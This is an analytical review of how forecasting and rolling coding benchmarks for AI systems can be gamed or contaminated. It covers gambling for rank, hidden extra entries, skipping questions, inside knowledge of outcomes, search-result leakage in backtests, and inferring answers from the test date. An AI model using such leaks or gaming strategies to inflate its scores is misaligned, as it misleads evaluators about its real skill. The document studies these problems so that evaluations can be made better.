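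Suppose a tournament has twenty questions about next year's policy, and every answer will be "yes" if the challenger wins an upcoming election and "no" if the incumbent wins. Each candidate has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler answers 100% on every question and gets 0 if the challenger wins and 1 if the incumbent does. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler finishes ahead half the time.

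The incentive to gamble is even stronger in a larger field. If ten honest entrants tie, each has a 10% chance of winning a random tie-break. If one of them gambles instead, its chance rises to 50%. The gambler can answer 60% instead of 100% and still beat its nine honest rivals half the time, with a score of either 0.16 or 0.36 and an expected score of 0.26.

Adding more questions doesn't stop a lucky guess from winning if the outcomes share a cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin that determines whether every later coin flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. The honest forecast is 50% for every flip, but after many flips, a forecaster who gives it will almost certainly lose to someone who guessed the hidden coin correctly. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the honest forecaster, 0.222 for the lucky guesser and 0.333 for the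 unlucky one.

A bet like this won the contest described in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. He thought other entrants were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which would also affect inflation and asset prices, so he gave those outcomes higher probabilities than he would have given each one separately. He expected that without an invasion he would have done much worse than the average entrant. He was right about the invasion, so his win reflects some insight as well as the gamble.

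The entrant in eighth place used a pseudonym several sentences long to explain that their forecasts were deliberately overconfident. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled what rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

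It is less clear whether AI systems do this. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough to base many related answers on one bet. Metaculus surveyed the developers of bots in its spring 2026 tournament and found that bots whose code pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to have lower average scores. The correlation (−0.30) was not significant after correction for the 33 features tested. Gambling for rank would also lower the average score, so this result can't show whether any developers were doing it.

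The gamble can affect a ranking even if nobody intends it. If several hundred systems favor different outcomes in an election, those that happened to favor the actual outcome will rise to the top, and their scores will overstate their skill.

### How much dishonesty pays

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a forecaster that knew the true probabilities in a tournament with 30 rivals and five numerical questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported those probabilities honestly, 16.2% when it distorted one forecast and 17.3% when it distorted two. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried many distortions and reported the best. With more than about ten questions, distorting a single forecast gained much less.

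In a simulation of ten yes-or-no questions with 35 entrants, skilled forecasters who answered 0% or 100% at random on the question closest to 50% reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who answered every question honestly reached it less often than any other group, including the unskilled one.

If everyone gambles, the forecasts become useless. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied contests in which all entrants have the same beliefs and only the winner gets anything. They prove that with enough entrants, each one's best response to the others is to answer 0% or 100% on every question. For a single event with a 70% chance, about 70% of the entrants answer 100% and the rest answer 0%. Nobody reports the 70% they all believe, and the winner is decided by luck.

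Twenty unrelated questions have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes, so this result probably needs far more entrants than any leaderboard has. But if all twenty depend on one election, there are only two combinations, and a few entrants may be enough.

A strong favourite has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster far ahead of its rivals can improve its chance of winning by moving its forecasts towards theirs. Suppose it knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while its rivals know nothing and answer 50%. If it reports 90%, it wins when more than 70% of the events go as expected, but if it reports 70%, it wins when more than 60% do. The benefit is tiny in practice, because with 32 unrelated events the favourite would already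 win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting 90%.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will stay roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's answers well. These conditions may hold fairly well at the top of a leaderboard, provided the questions are mostly unrelated.

### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Under such a rule, an entrant either wins or loses for each set of outcomes. There are finitely many patterns of wins and losses but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some dishonest reports must do exactly as well as the honest one.

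Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. With *n* entrants and one question, entrant *i* wins with probability

(1 / *n*) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − Brier score of *i*)

Suppose three entrants forecast 90%, 70% and 50%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25. The entrant who said 90% wins with probability (1 + 0.17 − 0.01) / 3, or 38.7%, where 0.17 is the average of the other two scores. The other two entrants have chances of 34.7% and 26.7%. An entrant can't affect the others' scores, so it can improve its chance of winning only by improving its own expected Brier score, which it does by reporting the probability it believes.

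In the election example with nine honest rivals, the gambler's chance of winning this lottery would be 12.5% if it guessed right and 2.5% if it guessed wrong. Its average chance is 7.5%, compared with 10% for an honest entrant.

In a tournament with many questions, the organisers can average each entrant's chances over all the questions and hold one lottery. This keeps honesty optimal even when the questions are related, but with *n* entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time. The organisers can instead hold a lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of unrelated questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the proof that honesty is optimal under this method requires that entrants can learn nothing about one outcome from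 another, which is false in the election example.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) relaxes the requirement slightly, ensuring only that an entrant cannot gain by reporting something far from what it believes. This reduces the number of questions needed. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues write in *WOMAC* (2025) that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and suggest that organisers dislike choosing winners partly at random.

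Srinivasan and colleagues propose a method without a lottery. It scores each entrant against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, giving more weight to those who did well on other questions. Suppose an event had a 5% chance but happened. An entrant who said 6% would normally get a very poor Brier score of 0.88. If the others' combined forecast was 4%, the new method would give that entrant 0.0004. On real forecasting data, the method's scores predicted entrants' results on other questions better than ordinary scores did.

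The new method has not been fully proven to make honest forecasting the best strategy, and it assumes the questions are unrelated. If all twenty questions depend on one election, the entrants who bet on the winner will have the best results on the other nineteen, so the combined forecast could reward the same gamble. It could also penalise a forecaster who was right when all the others were wrong.

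Lottery prizes also leave entrants a reason to gamble if a high rank is worth more to them than the prize, as Sempere and Lawsen point out. For an AI company, the publicity from announcing first place may well be worth more than a share of $50,000.

A more practical remedy, which Paleka and colleagues recommend, is to compare forecasters over several separate periods. Over four unrelated elections, the gambler who always answers 100% or 0 beats the honest forecaster outright only by guessing all four correctly, which has a one in 16 chance. A milder gambler who answers 60% or 40% can get one wrong and still win, and so finishes ahead 31% of the time. Four periods therefore don't remove the problem. The forecast dates must also be far enough apart that no single event affects more than one period. For example, two rounds held in September and October 2024 would both have depended on the US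 presidential election.

### Multiple and anonymous entries

An organisation with two entries can bet on a different side of an election with each, so one entry is certain to get a perfect score. The organisation can then announce that score and not mention the other entry.

Chatbot Arena let some companies do something similar with private versions of their models. In live forecasting, this is only a suspicion. ForecastBench publishes all the forecasts it receives, so no one can hide a bad entry, but some entries are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell whether red-lizard and blue-turtle, for example, belong to the same company.

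Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous to remove the publicity that tempts people to gamble. This works only if winners can't reveal themselves. If entrants can choose when to reveal their names, anonymity helps them hide failures. Organisers could limit the number of entries per organisation and have each one name its main entry before the outcomes are known.

Extra entries can also distort scores that measure forecasters against each other. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who creates many fake accounts that make bad forecasts on the same questions, so that the real account looks better by comparison. They show that this is possible but give no example. The fake accounts would not change the ranking if everyone answered the same questions, because all the real entrants would gain equally. The tactic could work at Metaculus in principle, because Metaculus uses peer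 scores and lets bots skip questions. However, the fake accounts would have to concentrate on questions that few rivals answered.

### Choosing which questions to answer

If organisers rank forecasters by average Brier score and ignore unanswered questions, forecasters can improve their scores by skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if it knows that probability exactly. An honest forecast of 20%, for example, has an expected score of 0.16, which is worse than 0.09. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen the average whatever the outcome.

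In the 2022 contest, an entrant who tied for third place reported skipping many questions on which they expected to be average or worse. A blank counted as the forecast of Scott Alexander, one of the organisers, who had entered first. Alexander finished in the 54th percentile, so skipping a question meant copying someone close to the middle of the field.

ForecastBench's 95% coverage rule and Metaculus's summed scores both discourage skipping questions. But Sempere and Lawsen show that summing scores relative to other forecasters rewards forecasters for answering even when they know nothing. Suppose two forecasters give 20% and 60%, and a third submits their average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two have an average Brier score of 0.40 and the third scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.20 and 0.16. Lower Brier scores are better, so the third forecaster beats the average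 of the other two by 0.04 either way.

Averaging scores over time can also remove a proper score's incentive to report honestly. Good Judgment Open, the company's public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores until the question closed. Sempere and Lawsen describe an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise resolves "no" after a year. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the forecaster's whole score, but if it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks.

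The site's forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started suspiciously high, but Sempere and Lawsen don't think forecasters were doing this deliberately. Dividing by the full scheduled period, even when a question closes early, removes the incentive. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw and that its superforecasters' own platform used a proper score.

### Training on past questions

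In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains models on live questions. Each day it collects upcoming events from 72 websites, uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, and keeps 500. One question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be between 84 and 85°F. In the evening, the model searches the web and gives a probability for each question. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and adjusts the model to favour the kinds of response that got better Brier scores.

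The researchers trained three small open models for eight days, then tested the original models and each day's version. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. Since all versions answered the same 500 questions on the same day, newer information can't explain the gains.

Some of the improvement may come from learning the question templates. A temperature rarely falls within a two-degree range, so a model can improve its score by giving every such question a low probability, without learning anything about the weather in Dallas. The models could also visit prediction markets, and Han and colleagues left measuring the effect to future work.

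There is also evidence of wider learning. The trained models improved in most subjects and did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones. Some beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But this extra test had at most 50 questions a day for five days and covered events only a day or so ahead.

Paleka and colleagues show how much a model can gain from patterns alone. They trained a small 2021 language model on questions that other researchers had generated from news articles, without giving it any news. On later questions with four options, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generated questions were written after the events, so they probably contained more clues than live questions would.

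*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecaster without showing it any outcomes, using another language model's grades of its searches, use of evidence and reasoning. On 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, one version's Brier score improved from 0.192 before this stage of training to 0.151 after it. The grades could not have directly taught it how often each question template resolves "yes", so this is some evidence that better research improves forecasts. However, a version trained on the same grades with a different algorithm scored 0.176, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

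Chai and colleagues worry that training on outcomes rewards lucky guesses. They checked 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors reached the right answer about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. Another possible explanation is that many of the errors they looked for don't affect accuracy much.

The Metaculus survey found no clear link between using MiniBench results to design a bot and doing well in the main tournament. The correlation was −0.07, but with only 37 bots, the survey could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

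Training on past questions can teach a model something useful, such as how often protests surge in Niger, just as human forecasters learn from their mistakes. It is gaming only to the extent that the improvement depends on how one benchmark words or selects its questions. Organisers could measure this by introducing new question templates without warning and checking whether a system performs worse relative to its rivals on them. ForecastBench's planned update to its dataset questions could provide such a test, if developers can't practise on the new templates first.

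### Inside knowledge and control of the outcome

Some entrants may know an answer because they decide it. FutureWorld's daily benchmark includes a question about which words Google will say on its next earnings call, with "Gemini Live", "Anthropic" and "TikTok" among the options. Google's staff could know much of the answer in advance, or change it. An AI company has the same advantage on a question about its own model's release date.

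This is only a suspicion for AI benchmarks, but one question can matter in a close contest. Answering 100% instead of 50% on an event that happens improves the Brier score on that question by 0.25. Averaged over 57 questions, the number used for the superforecasters' market score, the gain is 0.0044, almost as large as Cassi AI's lead of 0.0047. Organisers can avoid the problem by leaving out questions about entrants' own decisions.

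Outsiders might also be able to change a recorded outcome. Several ForecastBench templates ask what will be true "according to Wikipedia", which almost anyone can edit. A false edit would have to remain on the page until the system read it. Checking the page on several days or using another source would make such manipulation harder.

Market prices have moved after false information. Sempere and Lawsen recount how a fake polling firm, Delphi Analytica, published a poll in 2017 showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of US senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. The people behind the poll denied trying to move the market, and a political scientist who studied the case thought they mainly wanted to fool the press.

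A similar price move in a market that ForecastBench uses would affect the benchmark's difficulty adjustment. If someone pushed a price from 78% to 70% on the due date and the event then happened, the market's Brier score would worsen by about 0.042. Everyone who forecast that question would gain that much on entrants in other rounds, but nobody would gain on rivals in the same round. Averaged over 57 questions, the gain would be only 0.0007, so a manipulator would have to move many prices. Using each market's average price over several days would make the manipulation more expensive.

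### Disputing the rulings

After Astral Codex Ten announced the prizes for 2022, a participant pointed out flaws in how the organisers had resolved some questions. For instance, they had ruled that no cabinet-level official had resigned, although a science adviser who left technically had that rank. The corrections changed third, fourth and fifth place, and some very confident entrants moved a few dozen places. The organisers gave prizes under both sets of rulings, which put seven people in the top five.

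The complaint seems to have been justified, and organisers need a way to correct mistakes. But entrants have a reason to challenge only the rulings that hurt them, so the most persistent complainers could gain even if every correction were right. Committing to a resolution source in advance leaves less to argue about. Organisers can also check a random sample of rulings before publishing any scores, which could catch mistakes that no entrant had a reason to report.

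## Waiting for answers, and replaying past dates instead

A live evaluation can't score a forecast until the event is over, and by then developers have often replaced the model that made it. ForecastBench's main ranking takes 50 days, and Metaculus's full analysis of its spring 2026 season, which began in January, came out in September. The best of Metaculus's own bots that season used GPT-5.1, and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models, also in September. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight main models, seven of which had come out between July and September.

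The delay is a bigger problem for people who build forecasting systems. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that a team that changes its bot's prompt learns only months later whether the change helped, and by then the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots have all changed. The team can enter the old and new versions side by side, but it still has to wait, and one season may not be enough to show which is better. FutureSearch calls a lasting gain of 0.01 on the Brier scale substantial. It measured a lead of that size on 1,810 shared questions, with a margin of error of about 0.003. With that much variation, detecting the gain reliably would take about 330 questions, slightly more than Metaculus scored in its spring season.

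Questions that resolve quickly, such as those on FutureX and MiniBench, shorten the wait. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tested four models on all 104 matches and posted their paper on 20 July, the day after the final. But these tests measure a narrower skill. A forecast of tomorrow's match depends mainly on current form and injuries, while a forecast of next year's inflation depends on how several slow processes will interact.

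FutureSearch found some evidence that the time horizon matters. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 inside two sets of agent software, its own and the one supplied by the model's developer. On questions 30 days ahead, the two versions did equally well. On questions 60 days ahead, the developer's version had a Brier score of 0.154 and FutureSearch's about 0.145 (lower is better). A benchmark with only 30-day questions would not have shown this gap. The p-value was 0.03 and this was one comparison among several, so the result is only suggestive.

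### How a resolved question can reveal its answer

A backtest avoids the wait for answers. FutureSearch can score 1,907 past questions within hours, for about $2,000 a run. But the tester has to keep the outcomes from the model. The model may have memorised them, and scores alone cannot establish whether it has. Even if it has not, the questions or the search results may reveal the outcomes.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 resolved the question, so a tester could include it in a 2025 backtest. If she had still been alive in 2025, the tester could not have used it, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question would still have been open. A forecaster that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health.

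Published datasets have the same problem. Halawi and colleagues (2024) used questions that had resolved by January 2024, without removing those with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that, for this reason, at least 3.8% of the dataset could be answered without forecasting. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

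This shortcut helps only a model that knows roughly when it is being tested. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.20 used it to answer 10% of the questions perfectly, its score would improve to 0.18. That is twice the gain that FutureSearch calls substantial. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the tester could have confirmed the answer by now, whichever answer was correct.

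Writing questions after the fact introduces a different bias. News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions that a program generates from old articles rarely cover events that could have happened but didn't. They also include details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

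Other reasonable questions go missing. In 2024, someone could have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed in the first quarter of 2025, few later articles mention it, so the program probably never writes the question.

### Searching the past with today's web

Forecasting agents usually search for news, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Many researchers have relied on a search engine's date filter to do this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 resolved Metaculus questions and roughly 100 pages for each. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the forecast date for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.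 These percentages are approximate because a language model graded the pages, and its grades exactly matched human grades on only 76% of a sample.

Pages often change while keeping their original date. For a question about North Korean missile launches, a search limited to pages dated before November 2021 returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. An old article can also have a sidebar with current headlines, and some pages state the wrong date. Even an omission can leak the answer. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, a reader can infer that there was none by 2024.

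On 93 questions with at least one page that gave the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 when given clean pages and 0.11 when given the leaking ones. The effect on an ordinary backtest would be smaller, because these were the worst-affected questions and the model was given no clean pages alongside the leaking ones.

Even if a filter removed every later page, hindsight could still affect the order of the search results. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, and one of the top results was an article about the Electoral College. They attribute its high ranking to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They can't prove it, because they have no record of what Google would have returned before 2020.

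In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did make such a record for newer questions. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they searched four services for information on 150 open prediction-market questions and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, they ran the same queries again with date filters. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results came very close to stating the outcome.

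Removing later information can change scores more than switching models does. *OracleProto* compared a date limit on search results with the same limit plus a language-model filter that removed results containing information from after that date. Four models scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher out of 100 with the date limit alone. In the paper's main test, 11 points separated the best and worst of 27 model configurations. But the filter removed more than half of the results, including some legitimate ones such as schedules of future events, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

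### How FABench tries to repair a backtest

Wang and colleagues built FABench to avoid these leaks without limiting agents to a fixed collection of documents. It poses 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. AI agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket.

To avoid choosing events with hindsight, the agents are supposed to look for upcoming events in calendars and news published before July, and a fixed rule sets any threshold. One question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the initial estimate for the first quarter. That figure existed before July, so nobody could have chosen it to suit the outcome, which came out on 13 August.

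The agents being tested can search about 20.1 million news pages saved before 1 July, plus 684 Wikipedia articles in their last version before that date. The search ranks results using word statistics from the same pages, so later events can't affect their order.

Agents can also search the live web. Software fetches each page that Google dates to before July, removes menus and advertisements, and gives the text to a language model. The model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, judges whether all of the text was public by 1 July. If any of it is later, or the timing is unclear, the software withholds the whole page. It also blocks prediction-market sites so that agents can't copy the price.

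When agents used only the live web, the reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages, counting a page again each time a search returned it. The researchers then had 3,087 pages reviewed twice, once at the normal setting and once with more reasoning allowed. The more careful review found later information in 14 pages (0.5%) that the normal one had passed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's searches returned about 250 pages per question, so at that rate roughly one page with later information may have reached the agent per question, though most such pages probably wouldn't reveal the answer.

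The archive is a useful check because it can't leak. Searching both sources raised the models' scores by 3.4 points on average on the Brier Index, and the archive alone produced about four fifths of that gain, so leakage from the web is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

The gain may not hold for other dates. On 232 questions posed as of 1 March 2026, the best of three models scored 54.1 without search, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with the screened web. Those runs used an earlier version of the system, which allowed only 20 searches and page reads per question instead of 100.

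On 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. This is weaker evidence of market-level skill than it may seem, because FABench had no minimum trading volume and half of the 33 questions taken from Polymarket had attracted no more than about $10,400 in total.

A test on busier markets gave a different result. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only Polymarket events with regular trading and gave agents 18.8 million dated news articles to search. All 12 models did worse than the market. The test excluded events where the market was already nearly certain of the correct outcome, which, if anything, should have helped the models by removing some of the market's easiest successes.

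Replays also let researchers trace why a forecast failed, because everything an agent reads can be recorded. In FABench, every model gave at least a 72% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. The agents' searches had returned the industry's consensus, and agents that also found more pessimistic forecasts treated them as unlikely.

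FABench still has some of the flaws it was built to avoid. The agents that wrote the questions on geopolitics, sport, culture and weather, and some of those on health, could search the open web. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could see the outcomes when writing some of the questions. Some deadlines were also as late as the end of 2026, although every question had resolved by 17 September. A question that resolves months before its deadline usually resolves "yes", as in the Sudan example. The software that ran the GPT models gave them the date of the run, which could have helped them detect early resolution.

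One question was whether Kimi K3 would be released by the end of July, and Kimi K3 was one of the models tested. Such shortcuts may have had little effect overall, since without search no model beat a constant 50% forecast by more than about five points. But removing these questions would have made the test more convincing.

### What other replays freeze

FutureSearch's Bench to the Future uses web pages collected for each question before it resolved. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second edition, with 15 million documents, can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. A season of live questions allows much less precise comparisons.

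In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let agents search the live web instead of a frozen copy, and a language model removes results that are too recent or that reveal the answer. Turning this filter on lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. However, the filter is given the answer, so it can remove a genuine forecast because the forecast turned out to be right. In one case it removed a prediction of award nominations that was published two days before the announcement. Agents may then see only the mistaken predictions, which makes the test unfairly hard.

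*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) made the opposite error by keeping a question only if its archive strongly supported the side that later won. The archive was a frozen set of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, and each forecast date was one day before the market closed. Because the filter removed questions on which Reddit users were confidently wrong, trusting Reddit works better in Hindcast than it would in a live test. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, but the benefit is probably overstated.

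ForecastGym freezes search results in the order each service returned them. This comes closest to live conditions, but someone must record the results in advance, and agents can't choose their own searches. Switching search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models.

| System | Questions | What it freezes | What orders the search results |
|---|---|---|---|
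| Bench to the Future, second edition | 1,417 | Web pages collected before each question resolved | Today's Google |
| Agentic Time Machine | 141 | Nothing | Today's search engine, with a filter |
| Hindcast | 216 | Reddit posts and comments | A recent language model's measure of similarity |
| ForecastGym | 150 | Results from four search services | The original order |
| FABench | 287 | News pages and Wikipedia articles | Word statistics for the archive; Google for the web |

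Wildman (2025), in *Bench to the Future*, planned from the start to keep adding questions as models' training cutoffs advanced.

Replays also can't remove the wait for long-range questions. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026 with a June training cutoff, so at its release testers had only about three months of later events. That was enough for most of FABench's questions, but nobody can score a forecast about July 2027 before then. Replays of new models therefore favour short-range questions, as live tests do.

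### Whether replays rank systems as live tests do

A replay helps a developer choose between systems only if it ranks them roughly as a live test would. FutureSearch reports that its research found this, but its article gives no figures, and the company sells a forecaster that it develops with the replay. When the article was published, FutureSearch's bot was leading 163 entrants in Metaculus's summer tournament. That fits the claim, but it is evidence from only one system.

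Chai and colleagues report that scores on Agentic Time Machine had a correlation of 0.92 with live FutureX scores from one week in May 2026. But the 11 data points came from only five methods, four of which used the same base model, and repeated runs of a method were matched to a single live score. Live rankings also change a lot from week to week. The researchers' own system came 4th, 2nd, 1st and 6th in four consecutive rounds.

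Murphy is more cautious and says that a backtest does not establish how well a system would forecast live. A convincing study would test several dozen different systems live, then replay the same questions with each. No study of that size seems to exist yet.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks give feedback without waiting for answers or replaying past dates. They test whether a forecaster's answers to related questions contradict each other. For example, a forecaster that gives an event a 60% chance of happening should give it a 40% chance of not happening.

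*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. At those odds, it would pay a trader 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, making ten cents whatever happened.

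The paper's measure uses a market whose prices move as the trader bets, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. Let *a* be the forecast that the event will happen, and *b* be one minus the forecast that it won't. The guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)))

When the forecasts agree, *a* equals *b* and the profit is zero. In the example, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, so the profit is 0.0102, just above the 0.01 at which a forecaster fails the check. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 1% and 95% fail with a profit of 0.016, while forecasts of 50% and 46% pass with 0.0016, although both pairs add up to 96%.

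Passing these checks doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question and its opposite always passes this check. Contradictions may also account for only a small part of the error. In the example, the forecaster in effect gives the same event a 60% and a 50% chance. Replacing both with 55% would improve its average Brier score by just 0.0025, whatever the outcome. Developers could also have the system forecast each event once and calculate the opposite's probability from that answer, which would pass the check without improving the forecasts.

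## Rolling benchmarks in coding, mathematics and software repair

Rolling benchmarks use new tasks that already have answers, such as the problems from last weekend's programming contest, so testers can score a model the same day without the long wait for outcomes. But the answers are often public by then, or soon will be, so protection against contamination depends on each model's training cutoff.

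### Programming contests

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. Its first set had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Each problem carries the date of its contest, so a tester can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer doesn't publish a cutoff.

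To grade a model's program, a computer runs it on about 17 tests, and the program has to pass them all. Jain and colleagues had each model write ten programs per problem and reported the share that passed. AtCoder publishes its tests but LeetCode doesn't, so for LeetCode problems they had GPT-4 Turbo write code that generates test inputs.

The clearest sign of contamination came from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, the month the model was released. As with forecasting questions, such a drop can have causes other than contamination, but two comparisons make them unlikely here. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models had no comparable drop over the same months, so the later problems were probably not much harder. The DeepSeek model's scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady.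 Recency is a weaker explanation here than in forecasting, because recent news is little help with a programming puzzle.

The evidence is weaker for Mistral's Codestral, which solved 36.5% of problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. A modest change in difficulty could explain that gap.

Fresh problems also changed how models ranked. CodeQwen, a small open model, beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+, a fixed coding test, but trailed it by more than 20 points on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Harder problems would lower both scores but would not by themselves reverse the order. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned some open models too closely to the older test.

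LiveCodeBench had grown to 1,055 problems by its sixth release, which runs to April 2025. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training AI agents, still uses that release. This suggests that the benchmark is no longer getting new problems, though the researchers may simply have preferred that release. If the benchmark has stopped growing, it cannot guard against contamination in tests of current models such as Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data runs to June 2026, more than a year after the newest problem.

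In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticised the original benchmark for having tests so weak that some wrong programs passed. Their version leaves out LeetCode and takes problems from more demanding contests. They copy each problem while the contest is running, before solutions or discussions appear online, and grade programs with the organisers' complete tests. The set had 584 problems by 25 April 2025.

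LiveCodeBench Pro rates models and problems on the Elo scale that Codeforces uses for human contestants. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. In June 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2,116, which put it in the top 1.5% of contestants. It solved 83.1% of the easy problems, rated up to 2,000, and 53.5% of the medium ones. No model solved any of the hard problems, rated above 3,000.

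Those zeros are less informative than they look. Under the usual Elo formula, a contestant rated *r* solves a problem rated *d* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400))

A contestant rated 2,116 has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, so a person with the same rating would probably have scored zero as well. The hard problems showed that models were below the very best humans in spring 2025, but could not show which model was better.

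Copying problems early protects the test only for models that already exist. Zheng and colleagues note that o4-mini came out after they had assembled the set, so the test relied on that model's training cutoff, as LiveCodeBench does.

### LiveBench and software repair

LiveBench covers a wider range of tasks, including coding, mathematics and data analysis, and software grades the responses against known answers. It is designed to replace about a sixth of its questions each month. If the oldest questions always go first, the whole test is replaced in six months. Even then, only about a third of the questions are new to a model whose training data ends two months before the test.

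SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live do the same for software repair. Both use the format of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model gets a project's code from before a fix and has to change it so that certain failing tests pass. SWE-bench Verified uses a static set of issues, and OpenAI abandoned it after finding that models could reproduce some of the fixes. The two newer benchmarks draw on recent issues in public code projects.

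The tests for a software repair task usually come from the same update as the programmer's fix, so the organisers can't build the task until the answer is public. In a coding contest, the organisers write the tests before the contest and contestants publish their solutions after it. An agent with internet access could look up the fix on the repair task's first day. The agent's copy of the project must also leave out its later history, or the agent could find the fix there without going online.

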